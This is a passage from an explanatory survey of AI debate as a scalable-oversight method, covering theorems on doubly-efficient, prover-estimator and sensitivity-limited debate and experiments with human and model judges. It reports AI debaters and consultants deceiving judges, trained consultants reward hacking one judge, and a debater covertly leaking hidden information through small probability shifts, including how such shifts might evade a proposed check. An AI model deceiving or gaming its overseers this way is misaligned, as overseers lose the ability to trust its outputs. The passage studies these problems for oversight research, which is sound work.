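The 2018 theorem assumes that the honest debater can compute anything. Real debaters can't, so a lie that takes little computation to tell, such as a wrong count of primes, may take too much to refute. Obfuscated arguments exploit this imbalance. In self-play the debaters are copies of one model, so the critic has about as much computing power as the proposer. A useful theorem would therefore have to guarantee that refuting a lie takes about as much computation as telling one. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems of this kind, and each restricts the arguments a debater may use.

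### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave rules under which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem once, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They call the debate "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

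The task is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps call for a person's judgement. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. With cross-examination, the debate has three moves:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she writes the answer she expects a person to give.
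2. Bob works through the same steps and names one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and the earlier ones it depends on, and decides whether it is right.

For a task with *T* steps, each debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements stays fixed as *T* grows. During training, the debaters predict people's answers from what they have already learned about people, and only the judge's question goes to a real person. After training, the critic keeps running without human input, and users trust the proposer's output unless the critic reports a flaw.

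Bob can find the error by repeating Alice's work and comparing, because she has written everything down. For the same reason, the rules cover only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. To show that a huge number has no factors by ruling out each candidate, Alice has to write out every test, rather than halve the range and leave Bob to guess where the problem is.

### When people disagree

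Two people may disagree about whether a study is flawed, and one person may answer differently on different days. This brings back the noise problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018, because Alice could choose the random part of each step to suit herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take that choice away from her. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. Separate copies of the two debaters then each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides whether the answer is yes. If either number is truly random, so is the fractional part, and neither debater can steer it.

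Bob may stop the debate and dispute any probability. Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would call a certain caffeine study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

Alice could still shift many probabilities by amounts too small for anyone to detect. How much this helps her depends on the task. If the outcome is the verdict on one study picked at random, lowering the chance of a yes for every study by one percentage point lowers the outcome's chance of a yes by the same amount. If the outcome requires a yes from all 100 judgements, lowering the chance of each from 100% to 99% lowers the chance of an overall yes from 100% to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*, defined so that shifting every answer's probability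 by at most δ moves the outcome's probability by at most *K* times δ. The judge needs a number of answers proportional to *K*², so debate saves her work only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

Under these rules, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these probabilities.

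The number of judgements is fixed, but it can still be large. With *K* equal to 1, the published rules have the judge test Alice's probability to within a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million answers to the disputed question under the constants in the proof. A more careful proof could lower that number, but any poll precise enough for this test would be large.

### How little the judge has to read

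*Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, is about how much of Alice's record the judge needs to see. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

Their main bound comes from cross-examination. Any computation with a fixed number of steps can be drawn as a circuit, a network of *s* gates that each combine two bits into one.

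- Alice writes down the output of every gate.
- Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Picking out one gate among *s* takes log₂ *s* bits, and the judge reads them all.
- The judge reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which is three more bits, and checks whether they fit.

The total is log₂ *s* + 3. For a computation of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

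If Alice's result is wrong, Bob can always find a suitable gate. The first gate in order with a wrong value has correct inputs, so its value cannot follow from them. If Alice's record is correct but contradicts the answer she claimed, Bob points to the last gate. If her record and answer are both correct, he has no error to point to.

The judge could not read much less than this. If she reads *l* bits one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2ˡ places she could possibly read. When the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she must be able to reach all million places, which takes about 20 reads. Letting her choose at random lowers this minimum by at most three reads.

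The 23-bit count is a poor guide to how long a person would need. Twenty of the bits only give an address. The other three are quick to check because a gate performs a single logical operation, but many steps in a real task are much harder. An expert might need an afternoon to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, even though the answer is only one bit. The count also leaves out the time the judge needs to understand the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values as an open problem. They also list debaters with limited computing power, since the debaters in their paper can compute anything.

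### Betting on the critic's estimates

A computer can easily write Alice's record of a million gates, but a full argument for a hard claim may be too long for any debater to write. Prover-estimator debate goes back to splitting claims as the debate proceeds. Bob, the critic, now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to say where his estimates are wrong.

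Alice first states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true. A random draw with that probability picks an answer, and Alice receives a small opening reward if it matches hers. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
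4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, which in turn makes the current claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's estimate. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing.
5. She picks one subclaim to debate next, and Bob's estimate for it carries over.

In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true, and that verdict replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones.

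Suppose Alice claims that a number has no factor in a list of 64 candidates, when exactly one of them is a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the claim is false, but neither has time to find the factor. Alice splits the list into four groups of 16. Bob thinks exactly one group contains the factor and all four are equally likely, so he gives "no factor in this group" a 75% chance for each. Alice picks a group, splits it into four, and so on.

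| Current claim | Bob's estimate for it | His estimate for each subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| No factor among 64 candidates | 0% | 75% |
| No factor among 16 of them | 75% | 93.75% |
| No factor among 4 of them | 93.75% | 98.4% |
| This one candidate is not a factor | 98.4% | The judge tests the candidate |

If Alice says the last estimate is too low, she gains 1/64 in the 63 debates out of 64 where the candidate is not a factor. She loses 63/64 in the remaining debate, so on average she gains nothing. Her earlier bets also average zero because Bob's estimates in each round agree with those in the round before. She doesn't get the opening reward because Bob assigned her claim zero probability, but she would have received it for admitting that there is a factor. Under rules that make Bob choose which group to dispute, she would have won 63 debates out of 64.

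If Alice secretly knew where the factor was, she could pick the right group and bet that Bob's estimate was too high. The proof prevents this by letting Bob consult her strategy, so he can use whatever she can work out. Bob's estimates can be wrong as long as Alice can't, on average, tell them apart from the truth.

In the theorem, Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 4,096 with four subclaims but over a billion with ten, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts. The proof also gives no practical way to construct Bob, because its procedure needs the right answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run it. They prove that a good enough Bob of limited size exists, but rely on training to find him.

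### Which arguments are stable

Suppose the 64 candidates contain no factor and Alice truthfully claims so. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before. The estimates are still consistent with each other, so Alice's bets average zero until the judge tests the last candidate, when she earns 1/64. With 1,000 groups per round instead of four, she would earn a billionth. Bob can therefore reject the whole claim by doubting each subclaim only a little.

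The stability condition limits how well this works, because every split Alice makes must be ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

An argument in which 100 steps must all be right has a ρ of 100. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, there is only a 1% doubt about each step, but the argument is certain to fail. For the claim backed by 66 of 99 papers, a random check had a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie, so ρ is only about 4. It would also be about 4 with 6,600 papers out of 9,900.

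Stability therefore excludes the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, in which a single wrong step among many reverses the conclusion. It also excludes correct arguments that a single wrong step would overturn, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

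An honest Alice can be sure of a reward only if the argument is stable, but an honest Bob can keep the average reward for a false claim low even if the argument is unstable.

The original 2025 theorem defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, and credits three new authors with the correction.

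### The best possible rules, on one assumption

Those three and Brown-Cohen then wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), which gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim, until a person checks the last one.

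The same calculation gives the probability with which Bob should pick each subclaim. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong. If her claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so over *d* rounds he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

A debate with three rounds and 99 subclaims at each split has 970,299 questions at the bottom of its full tree. With a sensitivity of 4, one debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64, and 191 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. If all 99 subclaims had to be true at every split, the sensitivity would be 99 and random checks would save no work.

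A lying Alice can still win up to 63 out of 64 single debates, while an honest one wins them all. This gap is small, as it was for the hundred-step argument, but it now depends on a sensitivity that the rules limit instead of on the number of subclaims.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy under their rules, meaning each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to train. Their guarantee also applies to each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate applies on average over many questions.

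They also prove that no rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning the debaters and judge can learn about it only by asking it questions. If every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least 4 and there are three rounds, the critic and judge together must consult human judgement at least 58 times to be right 95% of the time. This count includes answers that the critic predicts for itself, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may answer only one question but the critic has to work through the whole tree.

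Chen and colleagues' single-AI spot checks rely on a related condition. If a fraction ε of the human judgements can be wrong without changing the result, the sensitivity is at most 1/ε.

Better rules would have to drop the black-box assumption. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical single-prover proofs can help, because nobody can read the code of human judgement. They suggest that future rules might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own rules mostly ignore.

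### Winning honestly with a second aim

All these theorems concern the verdict. A debater usually has many ways to win with true statements, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what else it could achieve by choosing among them. In the paper's example, the proposer proves that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict and also forms a view on who is to blame, which nobody debated.

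To measure this, they use the doubly-efficient rules for random answers, which tolerate small inaccuracies in Alice's probabilities because neither Bob nor the judge can measure them exactly. Alice can therefore raise every probability by a small amount Δ if some hidden fact is true, and lower it by Δ if it is false. As long as Δ stays below a limit, she wins almost exactly as often as she would without the shifts. The record's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the record largely reveals the fact.

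The leak is slow in this model. With *K* equal to 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2400, and Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The proof also assumes that no step is close to certain, because Alice can't shift a step that has only one plausible answer. A debater arguing in words has far more freedom, since it can choose which points to raise and in what order. The theorem doesn't cover that freedom, or whether the judge would notice the information or draw any conclusion from it.

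Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average error over Alice's recent steps. Small errors in the same direction then add up to an error the judge can detect. A window of 256 steps can catch shifts at the limit, and longer windows catch smaller shifts but require more work from the judge. They claim only that this restricts the strategy they studied. Alice would still pass the test if her shifts cancelled out within each window.

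### What the proofs take for granted

| Theorem | The judge | The debaters and their training |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Never errs | Both can compute anything and play optimally |
| Doubly-efficient, fixed answers | Always gives the same answer to the same question, and it counts as correct | The honest debater can predict human answers and write out or check the whole argument |
| Doubly-efficient, random answers | Varies at random, independently each time | As above, and small shifts in the answers barely affect the result |
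| Debate query complexity | Reads and calculates without error | Both can compute anything |
| Prover-estimator | Gives the correct answer in the last round | Alice can answer every subclaim and find a stable argument. Bob can use more computation than Alice. Training ends close to a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice committing first |
| Sensitive debate | Gives the correct answer in the last round | Alice can answer every subclaim and find an argument of low sensitivity. Bob can calculate the sensitivity. Training includes enough debates to catch rare losses |
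| Hidden information | Varies at random, as in doubly-efficient debate | Alice wants to pass on information as well as win, and Bob is honest |

None of the theorems shows that training a neural network would produce the strategies it describes. With prover-estimator debate, though, developers could check for success without knowing the correct answers. If its assumptions about training hold, Alice's average reward rises above a known threshold only when she is usually right.

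The assumptions about the judge are harder to check. The rules for random answers allow people to disagree, but they treat the share who say yes as the truth. If three quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound caffeine study because they misunderstand its statistics, an honest Alice has to report 75%, and Bob has no grounds to object. The debate then usually leaves out a good study even though both debaters followed the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether any debate could reach the right answer when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

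## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

A series of experiments between 2022 and 2024 tested how well real people and models judge debates, a question that proofs leave open. The experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers mostly chose science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, because a judge who hasn't read an invented story has little chance of guessing what happens in it.

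### What a quotation can settle

Most people who had 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, while people with unlimited time got them right. Each question comes with four answers, and the experimenters kept the right one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. Someone who has read the story argues for each of these two answers. From 2023 on, the experiments were hidden-information tests, so the judge could not open the story at all.

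One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Writers for both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The line proves that the masters want the passengers intact, but not who the masters are. The honest side then quoted the machine's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

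A judge who can't read the story can't check a paraphrase of that assurance, but can rely on the quotation if something confirms that it is genuine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a program searched the story for the quoted words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. A liar can choose which verified quotations to show but can't forge one, as with the revealed pixels in the digit experiment. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from the debates, a model acting as judge became less accurate, because the liar could invent more freely.

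Quotations also help the judge assess claims that no quotation can prove. The honest side said that bounty hunters never appear in the story. The judge can't confirm this without reading the whole text, but an opponent who knew of a passage about bounty hunters would have a strong reason to quote it.

### Two experiments without a gain

In the first experiments, the judges could read the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments. The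 judges did best with the story and quotations, and worst with the story alone. In a later survey, a quarter of the workers who replied said they mistrusted the arguments.

The two writers had worked independently, so neither had answered the other. To test whether replies would help, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to attack each of the existing arguments. They also replaced the crowd of judges with 16 people, the better half of a pilot group, and allowed them five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain. These are the percentages of their answers:

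| What the judge saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quotations | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| First quotations and arguments | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 |
| All quotations | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| All quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |

Judges seem to have done slightly worse when they saw arguments, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

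### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate ended, so a debater always had to expect the opponent to get another turn to expose a lie. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotations.

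Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started several months after the debates and the group of participants had changed by then.

Judges in consultancies scored worse on average than if they had said 50% at the start and stopped. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round, so stopping immediately at 50% would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies.

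Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the consultant hid a decisive piece of evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. In debates, an opponent could supply that evidence. The most common problem in debates, found in 46% of mistakes, was that the honest debater had overlooked something useful in the story. Judges also contributed to a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts by ending the debate after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie.

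The researchers also had GPT-4 argue in place of people. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent did not help. GPT-4 quoted far less of the text than people did and often repeated its quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

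### When models became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues found a clear gain from debate with models as debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, and gave each side three turns of at most 150 words. A consultant got 300 words per turn, so the judge read about as much either way. They chose 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their verdicts rather than how often they were right. The main test had 47 questions and 953 judgements.

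| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |

Khan and colleagues compare the 88% with a baseline of 60%, which is how often human judges chose correctly when they saw only the question and the two answers. The baseline came from a separate batch of 24 questions and 480 judgements, so the 28-point difference is approximate. The difference also reflects everything in the transcript, so it doesn't isolate what the opponent added. The ten-point gain over consultancy is a better measure of that. People who can read the whole story answer at least 89% of such questions correctly.

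Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy. Their confidence did help predict whether they were right. Judges were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

The paper's title refers to a further experiment, in which the researchers varied how persuasive the debaters were. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model, which had not read the story, estimated how likely each was to convince the judge. The version with the highest estimate went into the debate. In a variant, another model criticised the argument and the debater revised it. The researchers did not use the correct answers to choose among versions. They then held a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength, each of which argued both sides of every question. They gave each debater one Elo rating for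 defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones.

The stronger a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it argued for the right answer. If debaters had gained equally whether they argued for the right or the wrong answer, the judge would have been no better off. When two copies of the same debater meet, the advantage of arguing for the right answer determines how often the judge is right. The judge is right 64% of the time when that advantage is 100 Elo points, and 76% of the time when it is 200 points.

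The quotations probably explain much of this. Stronger debaters within the same family of models used more verified quotations. Searching for persuasive material gives both sides better passages, but the story usually contains more good passages for the right answer. The debater arguing for the wrong answer can still find a passage that seems to fit, as with the ship's masters, but an opponent who is also searching is more likely to find a passage that contradicts it.

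In consultancy, by contrast, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. For example, if a judge hears equal numbers of cases for right and wrong answers, and accepts 80% of the cases for right answers and 30% of those for wrong ones, the judge is right 75% of the time. If more persuasive consultants raise these figures to 90% and 60%, accuracy falls to 65%. Khan and colleagues similarly found that persuasiveness helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. They suspected that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

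The model judge was also too easily persuaded. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. If half the consultants are wrong, a judge that agrees this often can be right at most 60% of the time. So some of the gap between debate and consultancy in that experiment reflects a weakness of that particular judge.

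### Debaters trained by self-play

Picking the best of several arguments improves a debate without changing the debater. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the debaters, which is closer to the original proposal. Anthropic had earlier tried training Claude for debate, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It first learned to imitate transcripts from the two previous studies, then debated copies of itself. At each turn, one debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The researchers scored each version by the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, averaged over the continuations, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring version.

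The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time. It was more capable than the debaters it judged, so its only disadvantage was that it hadn't read the story. No humans judged the trained debaters.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions. The gain was small, but neither side had learned from correct answers during self-play, and the judge had never trained on these debaters. Training also raised the consultants' win rate, from 36% to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate.

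After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted less, though that trend was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech repeated its first. GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did but agreed much less about the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what appealed to one judge, a mild form of judge hacking, which is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors.

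### Finding evidence or weighing it

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still doubt that debate improves anyone's judgement, because debate may help only by finding evidence. A judge who can't read the story needs someone to find the relevant passages, and two debaters arguing opposite sides will find more of them than one would. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieval.

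The experiments give this objection a good deal of support. In the study with 194 workers, only the quotations helped, not the arguments. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge did better in debates made only of quotations than when it also saw arguments, because the arguments helped the dishonest debater more than they helped the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues measured the contributions separately by adding two stronger forms of consultancy:

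| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, but separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, neither written in reply to the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a second speech in reply | 77% |

Averaging cancels out a judge's general tendency to agree with whichever consultant she hears. If she is 80% sure of answer A after hearing its consultant and 70% sure of B after hearing the other, her average for A is 55%, which reflects only the difference in strength between the two cases. Averaging accounts for 4 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate, reading the cases side by side accounts for another 3, and everything else, including rebuttal, accounts for the remaining 2. Judges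 were just as accurate when each side gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each side gave two, so Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdict. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to be the main reason debate works.

One reply is that the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the debates between people, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, while in consultancies they saw 5.8% and made more mistakes. Judges in consultancies lacked the evidence a dishonest consultant preferred to leave out. A judge who asks a consultant for contrary passages and gets none can't tell whether none exist or the consultant is hiding them. An opponent with the same access to the story resolves that doubt. The same problem would arise with any body of material too large for the judge to read.

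Having an opponent may also matter more during training than in the finished transcript. A debater that pads its speech with unsupported claims loses to a copy that quotes the story, so training discourages padding even if neither debater mentions it. That would fit both the difference in habits between trained debaters and trained consultants and the results on harder questions, which Arnesen and colleagues defined as those where the initial model chose the wrong side to defend. Debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points on these questions and by 0.3 on the easier ones.

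The replies suggest that having debaters with opposing incentives retrieve evidence is valuable, but they don't show that debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow it. Khan and colleagues had little success when they tried debates without hidden text. They also expected debate in other fields to need its own kind of verifiable evidence, such as experimental data in physics. Even with stories, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the mistaken debate verdicts. A claim that rests on a large scientific literature would be harder still to demonstrate, and a model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any source.

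### Consultants who must defend the wrong answer

The experimenters made consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes consultancy artificially weak in the comparison with debate, since a consultant may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

The effect can be large. When Arnesen and colleagues let their initial model choose which side to defend, it chose the right one 66% of the time, so a judge who trusted it would have been right almost as often as judges were under single consultancy (68%). In the tests by Khan and colleagues, a stronger model that could read the story chose correctly 92.5% of the time, while the best model judge of a debate was right 76% of the time, so trusting the model's own choice would have worked much better than holding a debate.

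Michael and colleagues chose the even split to simulate the worst case of RLHF, but they acknowledged that a model trained that way may be right more than half the time. Trusting the model's choice works only as long as its answers reflect its beliefs, which an overseer can't assume. The even split also gives consultancy the same starting odds as debate, where one side always has the wrong answer.

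Double consultancy gives both answers an advocate, which reduces debate's lead from 9 points to 2. However, debate improved as the advocates became more skilled, while double consultancy showed no such improvement. That trend may matter more than the 2-point lead to an overseer who expects models to keep getting better at persuasion, though the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of question.

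Forced advocacy can also make debate look more effective than it is. The models in these experiments had learned from RLHF to be honest, and some conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues rewrote their prompts to discourage this, and concessions were rarer when the wrong answer was plausible. If a debater conceded every time it had the wrong side, the judge would always be right, but the experiment wouldn't show how well the judge could handle a debater willing to lie.

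## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

When the judge can read the whole problem and both answers, the debaters have no hidden evidence to give her and can only help her reason about what she sees. This is closer to the help a person would need with a superhuman AI.

### Nine sets of questions, four judges

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues was the first broad test of debate with weaker models as judges. They turned nine sets of questions into choices between a right answer and a wrong one. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered exam subjects, grade-school maths, logic puzzles, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The last set combined text with images, which the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges ranged from a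 small open model, Gemma 7B, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. When judges couldn't see the article, debate also beat answering without help for every judge except Gemma, much as Khan and colleagues had found with stories. But every judge did best when it read the article.

On the five sets that hid nothing, direct answering was harder to beat:

| Judge | Accuracy with a debate, compared with answering alone |
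|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and so didn't test oversight by a weaker judge. The results for the two judges of intermediate ability are therefore the best guide to scalable oversight, and those judges gained little or nothing from debate.

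Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those they traced the mistake to the judge's logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge didn't make use of it. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer.

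Asking judges to reason step by step before ruling either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges were relying on their own reasoning in place of the debaters' better reasoning.

### When the AI chooses its own side

Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen, and at debates where one debater was assigned the answer it would have chosen and the other defended the opposite answer. The AI's own choice was right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

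In this open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to agree with the consultant when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often but noticed wrong ones much more often.

Catching more errors doesn't always raise accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time. A judge in consultancy who agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, will be correct on 77% of questions. A judge in debate who accepts 80% of the AI's right choices and rejects 40% of its wrong ones will catch four times as many errors but be correct on only 74% of questions. With hidden articles, open consultancy did give higher overall accuracy than open debate. Kenton and colleagues still thought that noticing the stronger model's mistakes perhaps mattered most for training.

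### A critic that may agree

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates in which every participant chose its own position. They compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, using programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions and better in one. In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw the proposed solutions without the arguments.

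The worst results came when two proposers defended rival programs that were both wrong. The judge, GPT-5-nano, was right 62% of the time after consultancy but only 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako thought that watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections led the judge to assume one of them was right.

Faulty tests may have caused some of these apparent mistakes. In one task, the instructions asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test marked them all wrong. Elasky and colleagues later reviewed the 1,140 tasks in the original collection, and an automated check found problems in 57% of them. Faulty programming tests can't explain the puzzle results, where debate won only one of the eight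 comparisons.

In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues changed the tasks, the models and the rules. A proposer solves a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees, with reasons. Each then speaks twice more, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer explains its solution and there is no critic. This design removes the main objection to earlier comparisons, because no model has to defend an answer it disagrees with.

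The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks, which could be scored with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI. An answer to one of these puzzles counts only if the entire grid is correct.

Most solutions were right, so a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of rejected solutions that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. F1 combines the two:

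F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "wrong" and the F1 for "right". If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 38 out of 100.

The next table gives the judges' macro-F1, with figures from the June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. The third column gives the share of problems each model could solve alone.

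| Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone | Task | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | Puzzles | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | Puzzles | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | Code | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | Code | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | Code | 74.1 | 73.9 |

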